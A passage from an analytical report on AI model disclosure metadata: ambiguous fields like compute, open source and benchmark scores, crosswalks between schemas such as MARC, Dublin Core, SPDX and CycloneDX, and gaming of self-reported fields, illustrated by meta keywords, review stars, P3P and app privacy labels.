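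The guidelines allow a 30% error in the estimate, far too little to cover a twentyfold difference. Estimates can vary even under an agreed definition. *Thomson* reports that using measured rates of chip use at each stage of training gave an estimate about 2.2 times higher than assuming a uniform rate of 30%. This difference comes from measurement, so a better definition of the field would not settle it.

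### "Open source" as a tag

For ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may use, study, change and share the source code. An AI model also has parts such as parameters, training code and training data, and people disagree about which of them a developer has to release to call the model open source.

Some people use the "open source" tag for any model whose parameters they can download, even if the licence restricts who may use it. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption from some documentation duties, a model must have a free and open-source licence, and its parameters and information on its architecture and use must be public. The Open Source Initiative's definition also asks for detailed information about the training data.

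Larkspur-2 has an Apache-2.0 licence, and its record describes the training data only as "public web text to June 2025". If its parameters and the other required information are public, it could qualify as open source under the AI Act's wording but not under the Open Source Initiative's. A buyer who needs to modify the model may not mind, but a "yes" in the open-source field would mislead a buyer who wants to check the training data for copyrighted books. Some developers may choose the loosest meaning on purpose, but the open-source tag would be unreliable even if none did.

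### One benchmark name, several tests

Benchmark names cause the same problem. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Batzner and colleagues note that the published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differ because they came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that gives the model the questions and marks its answers. One harness might check which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers. Under a rule requiring a score of at least 60, the model would pass with one score and fail with the other, though neither score is a mistake.

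The scale of a score can also be unclear. Batzner and colleagues point out that 0.31 is a good score for toxicity, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test that measures the share of problems solved. Their format therefore has fields for a score's direction and range, as well as for who ran the test and with what settings. By May 2026 their database held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats.

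*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic warning for scores that may not be comparable. The warning appears when a model's scores on a benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between test set-ups or between the organisations reporting them. The two LLaMA scores would trigger it, as they are 14.9 points apart on a scale of 100. But the warning needs at least two scores, and many models may have only one. It can also miss differences that matter to a particular rule. If two testers gave Larkspur-2 scores of 0.88 and 0.92, the gap would be too small to flag, although only one passes the company's threshold of 0.9.

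### Fixing meanings without freezing them

Controlled values, a fixed list of permitted entries, are probably the simplest remedy. Three of the six video collections always used "Moving Image", the term from Dublin Core's own list of types. Ball State used that term for some videos and "Digital Video", "Streaming Video" or "QuickTime Video" for others. A shared list clearly makes videos easier to find. By Weagley and colleagues' own account, a search for "Moving Image" would find all 75 videos from the three consistent collections and some of Ball State's. That is at least half of the videos, although they say the search would miss most of them.

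A list of allowed values can't ensure that people choose the right one. Folkstreams' "text" was also on Dublin Core's list, so a validator would have accepted it. A yes-or-no field for "open source" would make the disagreement over the term's meaning harder to see, because publishers with different definitions would enter identical values.

Worked examples can settle questions that a definition leaves open. The Commission's calculations for models of around a billion parameters let developers check that they have understood the formula. An example that gives both total and active parameters would be especially useful, because it would prevent the most serious misunderstanding, which is confusing the two.

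Some disputes need a body that can rule on them. In the Every Eval Ever project, maintainers have the final say on contested decisions, and changes to the format go through a public proposal and review. The database keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records, with the difference in their settings visible, and the maintainers don't rule that either is the real one. The Commission can go further and say what it will count for the purposes of the AI Act, but its interpretation doesn't bind a model registry elsewhere that uses the same field name.

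The main objection to all these remedies is that meanings have to change as the technology does. The Commission says that a precise and exhaustive list of what counts as training compute isn't feasible, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. Publishers may also find a sensible new use for a field before its official definition covers it, as happened with schema.org.

Definitions sometimes need to change. The formula that multiplies total parameters by tokens worked for dense models but is wrong for mixture-of-experts models. Versioning the definitions keeps such changes from going unnoticed, as long as each record includes its version and each rule lists the versions it accepts. The Every Eval Ever format works roughly this way, adding fields in new versions without rewriting old records.

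Versions have drawbacks too. Old records remain in circulation, and publishers may be slow to switch, as they were with most of schema.org's replacement properties. Recording the underlying facts separately is more durable. With total parameters, active parameters and training tokens in separate fields, a consumer can redo the basic calculation when the definition changes, without asking the developer for a new record. For openness, the record could include the licence and whether the parameters, code and data are available, so each buyer can apply its own definition.

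This gives publishers more fields to fill in, and many already leave a lot blank. Batzner and colleagues require only a few fields so that their database can include older results, many of which lack details of the test settings. That is sensible for a research archive, but a company using the same records to decide which models to admit should not compare a score with its threshold unless the record identifies the harness and settings.

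## Crosswalks between schemas

Even when every publisher agrees on what a schema's fields mean, a consumer that uses a different schema may need a crosswalk, or table of matching fields, to convert the records. A search tool can also use a crosswalk to search several collections at once. In a 2006 survey of ways to make schemas work together, Chan and Zeng called crosswalks by far the most common method. They added that the people who make crosswalks usually consider only the names and definitions of the fields.

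Two fields can be related in several ways, as these examples for Larkspur-2 show.

| Relation | Source field | Target field |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | model name | name of model |
| Target is broader | test date | date |
| Target is narrower | date | test date |
| Partial overlap | share of harmful requests refused | share of all requests handled properly |
| No match | tester | none |

Most crosswalks just put an arrow between the two names, so the second and third rows would look alike even though they carry different risks. A test date moved into a general "date" field is still true, although the consumer no longer knows what happened on that date. But moving a general date into a "test date" field may make it false, because it could be the day someone edited the record.

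According to Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide for people who map vocabularies, only exact matches are good enough for translating data. Broader matches are useful for searching, since someone looking for apples will want to find Galas. But traditional crosswalks could not record whether a match was exact or broader. *A Reconsideration of Mapping in a Semantic World* (Dunsire, Hillmann and colleagues, 2011) notes that such crosswalks supported only equivalence, because conversion software can only move a value or leave it.

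Chan and Zeng describe two policies for fields without an exact match. "Absolute" crosswalking leaves the target field blank. "Relative" crosswalking puts every value in some target field, even if the match is inexact, so an artwork's technique might go into Dublin Core's format element. The relative method is better for search because it keeps more words in the record. The absolute method is safer for a release gate because the gate's rule can treat a blank as missing information, but could accept a near match as the required value.

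### A MARC field converted and converted back

*A Repository of Metadata Crosswalks* (Godby, Young and Childress, 2004) uses a library record for an edition of *Hamlet* as an example. MARC field 260 divides the publication details into subfields for the place, publisher and date. The table below shows these details converted to simple Dublin Core with the Library of Congress crosswalk (2008), then back with its *Dublin Core/MARC/GILS Crosswalk* (2001).

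| MARC subfield | Original | In Dublin Core | Back in MARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 $a, place | New York | part of publisher | blank |
| 260 $b, publisher | Penguin Books | publisher: New York : Penguin Books | New York : Penguin Books |
| 260 $c, date of publication | 2003 | date: 2003 | 2003 |

No words are lost, but a search for New York in the place subfield would now miss the book, and so would an exact search for the publisher "Penguin Books". The date is correct only because the return table maps every date to the publication date subfield. MARC also has a subfield for the date of manufacture, $g, which the first table maps to the same Dublin Core element. If this copy had been printed in 2005, that year would come back as a second date of publication.

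The Library of Congress warns that it doesn't expect records to convert to Dublin Core and back successfully, because the Dublin Core version no longer holds enough information. In its table for converting back, it instructs converters to put the code "dc" in field 042. This marks the record as derived from Dublin Core, so cataloguers know to be careful with the publisher and date. A converted AI record could carry a similar mark.

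Other crosswalks for the same two schemas give different results. The version that Godby and colleagues reproduce maps only $b to the publisher element, so New York is lost but the element contains only the publisher's name. That version would work better for a program that compares publishers' names, though a person would probably prefer the Library's 2008 version because it keeps the place.

The University of Mississippi Libraries' *Dublin Core to MARC Crosswalk/Mapping Decisions* maps both the publisher and source elements to 260 $b. The committee responsible had consulted the Library of Congress table, which maps source to a different field.

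*Issues in Crosswalking Content Metadata Standards* (St. Pierre and LaPlant, 1998), an early paper for NISO, set a standard that would rule out such differences. As Dunsire and colleagues quote it, a crosswalk is fully specified only if every implementation produces the same output from the same input. But a crosswalk could meet this standard and still be wrong if every converter made the same mistake.

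### Why the loss is permanent

If two different records convert to the same record, no program can tell from the result which one was the original. Suppose a cataloguer had typed "New York : Penguin Books" into the publisher subfield and left the place blank. The Dublin Core record would be identical to the one above. A program could guess the original by splitting the text at the colon, but this would fail if a publisher's name contained a colon.

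A crosswalk can't be reversed if it drops a field or combines several fields without labelling the parts. This usually happens when a schema with many fields maps to one with few, but it can also happen in the other direction. The Library of Congress' *Types of Dates for Electronic Resources in MARC 21 Formats* (2000) discusses Dublin Core date types that had no accurate equivalent in MARC, although MARC is by far the larger schema.

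Later conversions can't restore information that an earlier one dropped. If a model's record passes through a common schema with no field for the test date, the final record will lack that date, even if the first and last schemas both have a field for it.

Matches can also become meaningless when a program chains them. "Gala" has a broader match in "apple", and "apple" has a narrower match in "Fuji", but a Gala isn't a Fuji. *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes a new field in SSSOM, a standard format for sharing mappings, to record which earlier matches a program used to derive each new one. Someone who corrects one match could then find all the others that depend on it.

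### Pairs and hubs

Mapping each of *n* schemas directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way mappings. Mapping each one to and from a central schema, called a hub, takes 2*n*. For three schemas, both methods need six mappings. For four, the example Chan and Zeng use, direct mapping needs twelve and a hub needs eight. Connecting the six AI formats described earlier would take 30 direct mappings, or 12 through a separate hub.

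The Getty, a US arts institution, uses a schema for describing works of art as its hub. Chan and Zeng counted seven schemas mapped to it, and the University of Texas Libraries' *Crosswalks* now counts twelve. CodeMeta, a project for describing research software, similarly maps other formats to a common vocabulary, based mainly on schema.org. Its table has a row for each property in that vocabulary and a column for each other format, including those used for Python and R packages. An empty cell shows a missing match, but a filled cell usually gives only the other format's field name, so a reader can't tell an exact match from a near one.

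A small hub loses any information it has no field for, while a large one takes a lot of work to build and maintain. Dunsire and colleagues describe the Vocabulary Mapping Framework, a hub for publishers, libraries and educators. It contained about 30,000 statements about how people and works are related but did not cover details such as parallel titles. They add that each new term in a hub should prompt a review of the mappings around it, since the new term may be a better match.

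For AI records, a small hub schema could work if it covered only the fields that trust rules compare and linked to the original record, which consumers with unusual rules could consult. The hub's designers would still have to agree on what a safety score means.

### Converting a model's record

Suppliers already convert bills of materials between SPDX and CycloneDX, though the two formats don't match field for field. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found that 15 of the tools it examined (18%) could convert, merge or compare the formats. Many used a third format internally as an intermediate step. According to the study, these intermediate formats can treat different fields as equivalent, which leads to inconsistent results.

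CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a sample record for an invented text-to-speech model. The field mapping in *SBOM Analysis* (2025), a public draft from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows what would happen to some of the record's values if they were converted to SPDX.

| CycloneDX field | Sample value | SPDX field in ENISA's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| bom-ref (identifier) | component-t2s-model | SPDXID |
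| name | text-to-speech-model | name |
| version | 2.0 | versionInfo |
| publisher | Example Inc. | annotations |
| type | machine-learning-model | not listed |
| group | ExampleGroup | not listed |
| pedigree (base model) | base-phoneme-model 0.9.0 | not listed |

The identifier, name and version convert easily. The publisher becomes an annotation, which is a comment attached to the record, so a program that checks SPDX's supplier field won't find it. A converter might instead copy the publisher into the supplier field, especially if the target version requires a supplier. This would be correct only when the publisher was also the supplier.

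The most serious gap in ENISA's mapping is the base model. A converter that followed only this mapping would drop the information a buyer would need to reject every model derived from one with a known flaw. SPDX can record that one component descends from another, so a better converter could keep that information.

ENISA also estimates how well each kind of information survives conversion.

| Information | SPDX to CycloneDX | CycloneDX to SPDX |
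|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 100% | 100% |
| Core metadata | 95% | 95% |
| Vulnerabilities | 95% | 95% |
| Dependencies | 90% | 90% |
| Licensing | 75% | 85% |
| Build provenance | 70% | 85% |

These percentages are weak evidence because ENISA doesn't explain how it calculated them. The 95% for vulnerabilities is hard to reconcile with ENISA's listing of vulnerability extensions as unique to CycloneDX. The figures are also for ordinary software rather than AI systems. ENISA describes AI support in CycloneDX as still under way, although the format already has model cards.

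Even if the figures are accurate, they are discouraging for automatic decisions. ENISA recommends that a converter preserve more than 85% of critical fields, but it estimates that conversion from SPDX to CycloneDX falls short of that for licences. It advises keeping the original SPDX file alongside the converted one. Anchore's *Format Conversion*, the documentation for the SBOM tool Syft, similarly advises users to keep Syft's native file and generate other formats from it, because converting directly between two outside formats loses data.

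### The G7 elements and the EU's lists

The G7's list of elements for an AI bill of materials has no file format, so suppliers need to map it to one before they can use it. Allan Friedman, who worked on software bills of materials in several US government roles, told CyberScoop that mapping the guidance could be one of the next steps. Friedman also thought the word "minimum" in the title was misleading, since the elements are optional.

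The sbomqs proposal, *Minimum Elements*, sketches how a crosswalk to CycloneDX might work. It uses an earlier German paper on AI bills of materials rather than the final G7 list, and its author calls it a "first take". A model's name and licence have obvious places. Details of how the model was created can go in the model card or in "properties", a list of name-value pairs whose names anyone can invent. A consumer's program will find details in "properties" only if it looks for the name the supplier invented.

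The mapping is weaker for guardrails, the measures that limit what a system will do. The proposal represents them with a link of type "other" to outside documentation, so two suppliers could follow the mapping correctly and still give a release gate nothing to compare. The proposal leaves the characteristics of the whole system for later.

OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026) takes the hub approach, linking the 50 G7 elements to a neutral vocabulary and marking 29 matches as exact and 21 as close. But the 50 elements map to only 36 concepts, so several elements share a concept. Some of this sharing is harmless. For example, a model and a dataset can both have a "component name", because a bill of materials lists them as separate components.

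Other shared concepts could cause mistakes. The name and version of the tool that made the record are both close matches for a single "tool" concept, so a program that chained the two matches could treat a tool's name as roughly equivalent to its version. Security metrics and operational performance share another concept, so a robustness score and an uptime figure could both be labeled "performance metric". A rule requiring a score of at least 0.9 might then admit a model because of its high uptime.

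The file is at version 0.1.0 and has at least one apparent error. It defines an element called "sbom-author-signature" but attaches the corresponding requirement to "sbom-integrity". A program that looked up the requirements for the signature would find none. Ordinary syntax checking wouldn't catch this, because both names are well formed.

*Baseline-information Obligations Mapping ontology*, a project with the same design, covers more target schemas. Its mapping from the G7 list to a development version of SPDX 3.1 has 52 rows. Its mapping to MLDCAT-AP, schema.org and related vocabularies has 94, or nearly two per element, so a converter may have to choose between several target terms or split a value among them. The project lists no mapping to CycloneDX.

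The same project maps the EU AI Act's registration items to these vocabularies in another 74 rows. Those items are separate from the documentation form for general-purpose models, so a developer who has completed them may still have parts of the form to fill in. Developers could reuse some entries, though, such as the provider's name, which should be the same in both.

Comparisons between governance frameworks can look much like field crosswalks. Morgan Lewis discusses how the G7 list might help organisations meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Rajbahadur and colleagues checked SPDX's AI fields against the Act and a family of IEEE ethical standards. Such a comparison can show that a field and a legal clause concern the same topic, but it can't move a value from one to the other. A supplier who fills in the field may still not have met the legal duty.

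### Keeping a crosswalk current

Godby and colleagues argue that each version of a standard needs its own crosswalk. They propose storing the mapping table together with the exact source and target standards, with all three in one form for people and another for software. They found that even the well-established crosswalks between MARC and Dublin Core often lacked some of these six parts.

A crosswalk can become outdated when one of its schemas changes. The RDA Metadata Standards Catalog's *MARC (Machine-Readable Cataloging) to Dublin Core* lists only two versions of the Library of Congress's crosswalk, from 2001 and 2008. In 2011 MARC gained a new field for publication details, 264, which many libraries now use in place of 260. The 2008 table has no row for 264, so a converter that followed it literally would find no publisher in many newer records.

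Updating a crosswalk in only one direction can also introduce errors. The fragment that Godby and colleagues printed in 2004 maps the author field to Dublin Core's creator element, and the 2001 return table maps creator back to "author". The 2008 table instead maps authors to the contributor element. A converter that combined the 2008 table with the 2001 return table would change Shakespeare from *Hamlet*'s author to a "collaborator".

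AI formats change faster than library standards. In August 2025, *TR-03183-2* (2025), a guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, raised its minimum versions to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 and added a section on mapping fields. ENISA's draft that December included a mapping for CycloneDX 1.5 and SPDX 2.3, both older than the German guideline accepts.

ENISA's mapping puts SPDX's declared and concluded licences in the same CycloneDX field. CycloneDX 1.6 added a label that can distinguish them, but a converter written for version 1.5 wouldn't use it. Someone reading the converted record would then be unable to see that the publisher and the record's author disagreed about the licence.

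Nobody is automatically responsible for maintaining a crosswalk. Each schema's owners control only one side of it, and a third party may lose interest or funding. Godby and colleagues report that some practitioners saw crosswalks as a local stopgap until one standard won, while others hoped that crosswalks could become standards themselves. The second view fits AI disclosure better, since SPDX and CycloneDX both have established users. Standardizing a crosswalk between them would require the groups that maintain them to publish an agreed mapping with each release and test it on real records.

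### Mapping with language models

A current language model can read two specifications and draft a crosswalk in minutes. The *Baseline-information Obligations Mapping ontology* includes a guide for AI agents that continue the work. Someone still has to decide whether each match in the draft is good enough for its purpose.

Mapping Commons gives rough estimates, based on experience, of the effort involved. Automatic matches with no review take very little effort and may suit uses that tolerate many errors. A quick human check takes 10 to 100 seconds per match. When a mapping feeds directly into decisions such as which drug to recommend, each match needs 10 to 30 minutes of careful review, and sometimes more.

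For the 50 G7 elements, assuming one match each, the quick check would take 8 to 83 minutes and the careful review 8 to 25 hours. Mapping six formats of that size to each other in pairs would take 250 to 750 hours of careful review, compared with 100 to 300 hours through a hub. At least part of the work has to be repeated whenever a format changes. A gate that admits AI models without human review probably needs carefully reviewed mappings for the fields in its rule, but not for all 50.

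Language models could also do much of this review. They can compare thousands of real values with the definitions, which the makers of older crosswalks seldom did. They would still have trouble where the intended meaning isn't written down. Mapping Commons notes that a human mapper sometimes has to ask the people who run a database what they meant by a term.

There still seem to be no good measurements of how accurately language models map AI disclosure fields. Agreement with an expert's crosswalk would be a weak test because experts disagree. Godby and colleagues examined crosswalks between Dublin Core and a schema for educational materials, and found that all of them differed in meaning. A more useful test would apply the same trust rule to the original and converted records and count how often the decision changed. A converter that preserved 95% of the fields could still change many decisions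 if the missing 5% included the test date.

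## Gaming of self-reported fields

Even a perfect crosswalk copies false values. Gaming means choosing a value for its reward, so it depends on the publisher's motives, whereas even honest publishers can leave fields blank, misread definitions and choose bad mappings. For example, if a rule requires a safety score of at least 0.9, Larkspur-2's developer could fill in the field in several ways.

| What the developer does | What to call it |
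|---|---|
| means to type 0.39 and types 0.93 | error |
| leaves the field blank | omission |
| runs two different tests and publishes the better result under that test's name | favourable but true selection |
| runs one test eight times and enters the best score as if it were the only one | gaming |
| gets 0.88 and types 0.93 | gaming |

The value in the third row is accurate for its field, though it can mislead a buyer about the model as a whole. The fourth row is a borderline case, since the same number would be accurate in a field labelled "best of eight runs". Leaving a field blank can be as calculated as lying if the developer knows the score is bad and the rule allows blanks.

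The first and last rows produce identical records, so anyone looking for gaming has to infer it from patterns, such as errors that mostly favour the publisher or thousands of publishers copying the same wrong value from one source.

### When silence is bad news

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers will sometimes voluntarily disclose even unflattering facts, because buyers will assume something worse if they don't.

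Suppose five developers have models that would score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on a safety test, and buyers pay more for a higher expected score. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 0.7, so the developers with 0.8 and 0.9 gain by publishing their scores. The average of the three silent models is now 0.6, so the developer with 0.7 publishes too. That leaves an average of 0.55, so the developer with 0.6 publishes, and buyers can work out that the last model scored 0.5. Economists call this unravelling.

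The result holds only if buyers can verify developers' claims. A developer in this example may keep quiet but can't publish a false number. If it could, the developer with 0.5 would publish 0.9.

Disclosure also has to be free. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 0.08 points, the developer whose model scores 0.6 stays silent, because publishing would raise buyers' estimate by only 0.05. Buyers then continue to judge the bottom two models by their average.

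Finally, buyers have to be sceptical of missing results and know that a developer who reports nothing has a result to hide. AI records haven't reached full disclosure this way. Most of Hugging Face's model cards had no evaluation section in 2022, and many of their uploaders had probably never run a test. A release gate that accepts blank fields makes the problem worse, because a missing result passes just as a good one would.

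### Claims nobody can check

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed cheap talk, in which claims carry no direct penalty and nobody can verify them. They showed that how much information the claims convey depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are.

In a standard example, a developer knows its model's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to place exactly that much trust in the model, while the developer always wants 0.1 more. If the buyer believed exact figures, the developer would inflate them, but the buyer can still learn something from a rougher message. The developer says "low" when quality is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the buyer responds with the average for each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to switch. However, the buyer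 can't distinguish a model at 0.31 from one at 0.99. Once the developer wants 0.25 more than the true quality, the buyer learns nothing even from a rough message.

A release gate is a harder case, because the developer wants its model admitted regardless of quality. If a self-reported score of 0.9 is enough for admission, nobody can verify it, and lying carries no penalty, every developer will enter at least 0.9. Unverified self-reporting works well, though, when the person reporting and the person relying on the report want the same thing. Someone who wants people to load a dataset, for example, has every reason to give the right column names.

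### What a lie has to cost

A publisher who cares only about money has reason to make a false entry when the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the gain is 100 and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty must exceed 5,000 to deter the lie. If checks catch half of all false entries, a penalty just over 200 is enough.

This assumes that a caught publisher keeps the gain. If it must return the gain, the additional penalty at a 2% chance of detection only has to exceed 4,900, which is hardly different. But if returning the gain is the only penalty, publishers still gain on average by lying unless detection is certain.

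Doctorow's first objection to metadata is that people lie. The deterrence condition adds a rough prediction that they will lie in fields where the reward is high and checking is rare or difficult. Very large penalties, however, also frighten honest publishers who are unsure of the right answer.

### The keywords tag

The keywords tag was a list of words, hidden from visitors, that site owners put in a page's code to tell search engines what the page was about. According to *Death of a Meta Tag*, a 2002 ClickZ article by the search journalist Danny Sullivan, Infoseek and AltaVista began reading the tag in early 1996. Inktomi and Lycos followed, and by mid-1997 four of the seven major search crawlers used it.

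Some site owners filled the tag with misleading words or repeated one word many times. Excite refused to support it for that reason, and Lycos dropped it in 1998. AltaVista stopped supporting it in July 2002, explaining that repetition and spam had made the tag "an unreliable indication of site content and quality". Inktomi still supported it but gave it little weight among many other factors. Yahoo continued that support after Inktomi, but announced in October 2009 that it had stopped several months earlier (Search Engine Watch, 2009).

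Google (2009) gave much the same reason for ignoring the tag, adding that site owners could stuff it with irrelevant words without typical visitors noticing. Google's post and ClickZ both cite abuse as the problem, but the post implies that Google once used the tag, while ClickZ reports that it never did.

None of these companies published a count of misleading tags, so the evidence is their own testimony. That testimony is fairly reliable because they could see the data and would have benefited from tags that accurately described pages. Inktomi's experience also suggests that a gamed field can keep some value if a program gives it little weight. Low weight also reduces the reward for gaming the field, but a release gate with a fixed threshold can't reduce the reward this way.

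### Star ratings

Review markup was more valuable to site owners than keywords because Google displayed the publisher's own rating as stars beside the link.

By February 2014 Google was sending some site owners a penalty notice headed "Spammy structured markup". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sends Manual Actions For Rich Snippet Spam & Spammy Structured Markup* (2014) reproduces one, which covers markup that is misleading or describes content visitors can't see. Google had already cut enhanced results by 15%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Latest Manual Action Penalty*. Beyond reviews, Google (2017) warned publishers who were marking up coupons and vouchers as events, and threatened to disable all of an offending site's markup in search.

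In September 2019, Google announced that it would no longer show stars for a business or organisation that controlled the reviews of itself on its own site, even if it displayed them through another company's widget (Google, 2019). Google calls such reviews "self-serving". The new rule removed the reward where the publisher had both a motive to cheat and control over the value, without requiring anyone to decide whether a review was true.

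Review stars became less common in Google's results within days of the update. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data Shows A 4-5 Point Drop In Review Rich Results In Google* (2019) reports that the share of search results with stars fell from 39.2% to 35.8% in Moz's tracking and from 42.5% to 37.3% in RankRanger's. These figures don't show how many of the withheld stars were false. The update also restricted stars to 17 kinds of thing and their subtypes, so the self-serving rule accounts for only part of the change.

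The rule left gaps, such as letting a cooking site earn stars from visitors' reviews of its own recipes. Google also did not penalise self-serving reviews as such, and it told site owners they could leave the markup in place.

Google's penalties for false markup look weak under the deterrence condition. According to Google's *General structured data guidelines*, an offending page loses eligibility for enhanced results but keeps its ranking. A site that can't earn stars honestly therefore risks little more than losing the fake ones. A large shop with thousands of legitimate ratings has much more to lose. Google also acknowledges that automated tools can't easily test its quality rules, including the ban on fake reviews, so the chance of detection may be low as well.

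### P3P and the cookie filter

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) is probably the closest precedent for an AI release gate, because a browser read the disclosure and acted on it automatically. The World Wide Web Consortium published the standard in 2002. A website could describe its handling of personal data in a full policy file and summarise the part about cookies in a "compact policy", a string of short codes. The code TEL, for example, meant that the site used data for telemarketing.

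Versions 6, 7 and 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer used the compact policy to filter cookies. By default, the browser rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertiser, if it came with no compact policy or with codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. A site whose cookies were blocked could get them accepted by changing its codes, whether or not it changed its privacy practices.

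In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. They found at least one fault at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Sites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe did no better. Hosting companies inflated the total, since six domains accounted for 40% of the faulty policies. The rate was 24% when counted by domain.

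Internet Explorer missed these faults because it looked only for unsatisfactory combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and never checked that the required ones were there. Under P3P's rules, a missing code meant the site did not engage in the practice that code described, so a site could look better by leaving codes out. Amazon's entire compact policy was "AMZN". Facebook's was once "HONK", but by 2010 it consisted of two codes about resolving disputes. The browser accepted both Amazon's policy and Facebook's newer one.

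About 98% of the faulty policies got past the default filter, as did more than 99% of the policies without detectable faults, so the first figure is weaker evidence of gaming than it appears. Almost every site that published codes published ones the filter accepted, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. But honest sites could have produced the same result if those with unsatisfactory practices saw no point in publishing codes that the browser would reject.

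The copied policies are better evidence of gaming, because Leon and colleagues traced two of the most common strings to web pages that recommended them as a way around the filter.

| | Microsoft support page | O'Reilly blog |
|---|---|---|
| Sites using the recommended codes | 2,756 | 4,360 |
| Faults a program could detect | required codes missing | none |
| Sites that also had the full policy P3P required | 31 | 12 |

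Together these two strings appeared at 21% of the sites. A stricter browser would have caught the first but not the second, which was more common and obeyed every rule the researchers tested. They looked for privacy policies on 30 sites that used the second string. They couldn't find one on 15 of the sites, and none of the other 15 policies properly matched the codes.

Many of these site owners probably wanted a working site and weren't trying to deceive anyone about privacy. Microsoft offered its string because Internet Explorer could treat content inside a page frame as coming from a third party even when it came from the same server. Owners with this problem could paste in the codes to fix it. That still counts as gaming, because they chose the codes for their effect on the browser. It suggests that a badly designed browser check can push honest publishers to make false statements.

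Hardly anyone faced a penalty for a false P3P policy. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that these policies were legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had brought no case over a false machine-readable policy. Leon and colleagues thought that errors would decline if the browser checked for them, but that mistakes programs can't easily detect might increase.

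Internet Explorer's filter acted on the compact codes, not the full P3P policies. An earlier study that Leon and colleagues cite found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies. People have no reason to game a field that nothing depends on, but they may still get it wrong through carelessness.

### App privacy labels

Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. On both, developers declare what data an app collects and why. The main readers are people choosing an app. Developers can benefit from giving flattering answers, since research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found that labels disclosing sensitive data reduce demand for an app.

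Researchers can check these labels by running an app and recording what it does. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for iPhone apps. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) tested popular free Android apps, and *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

| Study | Apps tested | Compared with | Apps with a mismatch |
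|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 | Apple's label | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | about 4,000 in the last round | Google's label | 81% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 | Apple's label, privacy policy and privacy manifest | 58% |

The percentages aren't comparable, and none reliably estimates the rate for a whole store. Xiao and colleagues chose apps that used sensitive functions, including many whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. On the other hand, their tool found only about 61% of the problems that people found by hand in a test sample.

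The 81% figure probably overstates rule-breaking. Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected when an app accessed it on the phone, but Google requires disclosure only if the data leaves the device. Their 44% figure for undeclared sharing was based on network traffic, but it still includes some transfers that Google exempts, such as those to companies processing data for the developer.

The privacy manifest in the third study resembles an AI disclosure more closely than a label does. Since May 2024, developers have had to include this machine-readable file with their apps, mainly so that Apple's review tools can check it. Xiong and colleagues found that manifests were often incomplete or didn't match the data the apps sent.

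Some developers seem to have gamed their labels. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that used data for advertising but whose developers gave the purpose as "App Functionality", which users generally find more acceptable. Another 169 apps passed sensitive data through the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules might not require disclosure. All 15 faulty apps made with Appy Pie, an app-building service, carried the label "Data Not Collected", although their privacy policies or descriptions mentioned collecting data.

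Much of the rest looks like error. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies to code from other companies, which developers add for purposes such as advertising and may not fully understand. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of the guides that such companies provide and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague about what the code collected. One analytics company's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't list location among the data developers should declare.

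Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, surveyed 41 Android developers and found that 15 didn't sort their data into Google's categories. Developers were generally confident that they knew what their apps collected, but less sure how to report it on the form. The survey is evidence that confusion is common, but it is weaker evidence that gaming is rare, because people are unlikely to admit to lying in a survey.

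Over-reporting is harder to explain as gaming. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found developers declaring data that their apps didn't collect, even ten months after Google's deadline. This could reduce their downloads. They may have over-reported out of caution, since Khedkar and colleagues found that developers worried about Google rejecting their apps. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, in which 60% had inconsistent labels. Developers have much the same motive to make an app look good in both stores, so different definitions and app versions are more likely causes than gaming.

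*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps and found that they disagreed on about a third of entries, mostly because the label left out something in the policy. Developers may be making the label look better because shoppers see it. But companies often write policies broadly to cover anything an app might do. The study also treated a vague statement about sharing as covering every kind of data the app collected. Since developers write both documents, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong.

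Honest mistakes can still favour the publisher. A developer who declares too much may lose downloads and so has a reason to recheck the label, while one who declares too little may never notice. Arkalakis and colleagues found that only 81 apps corrected their discrepancies between March and June 2023, while 3,282 kept them. Whether an error is deliberate makes no difference to a program reading the label, but it does affect the remedy. Penalties work on developers who are cheating, while confused developers need clearer definitions and better tools.

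### Rewarded fields that stay accurate

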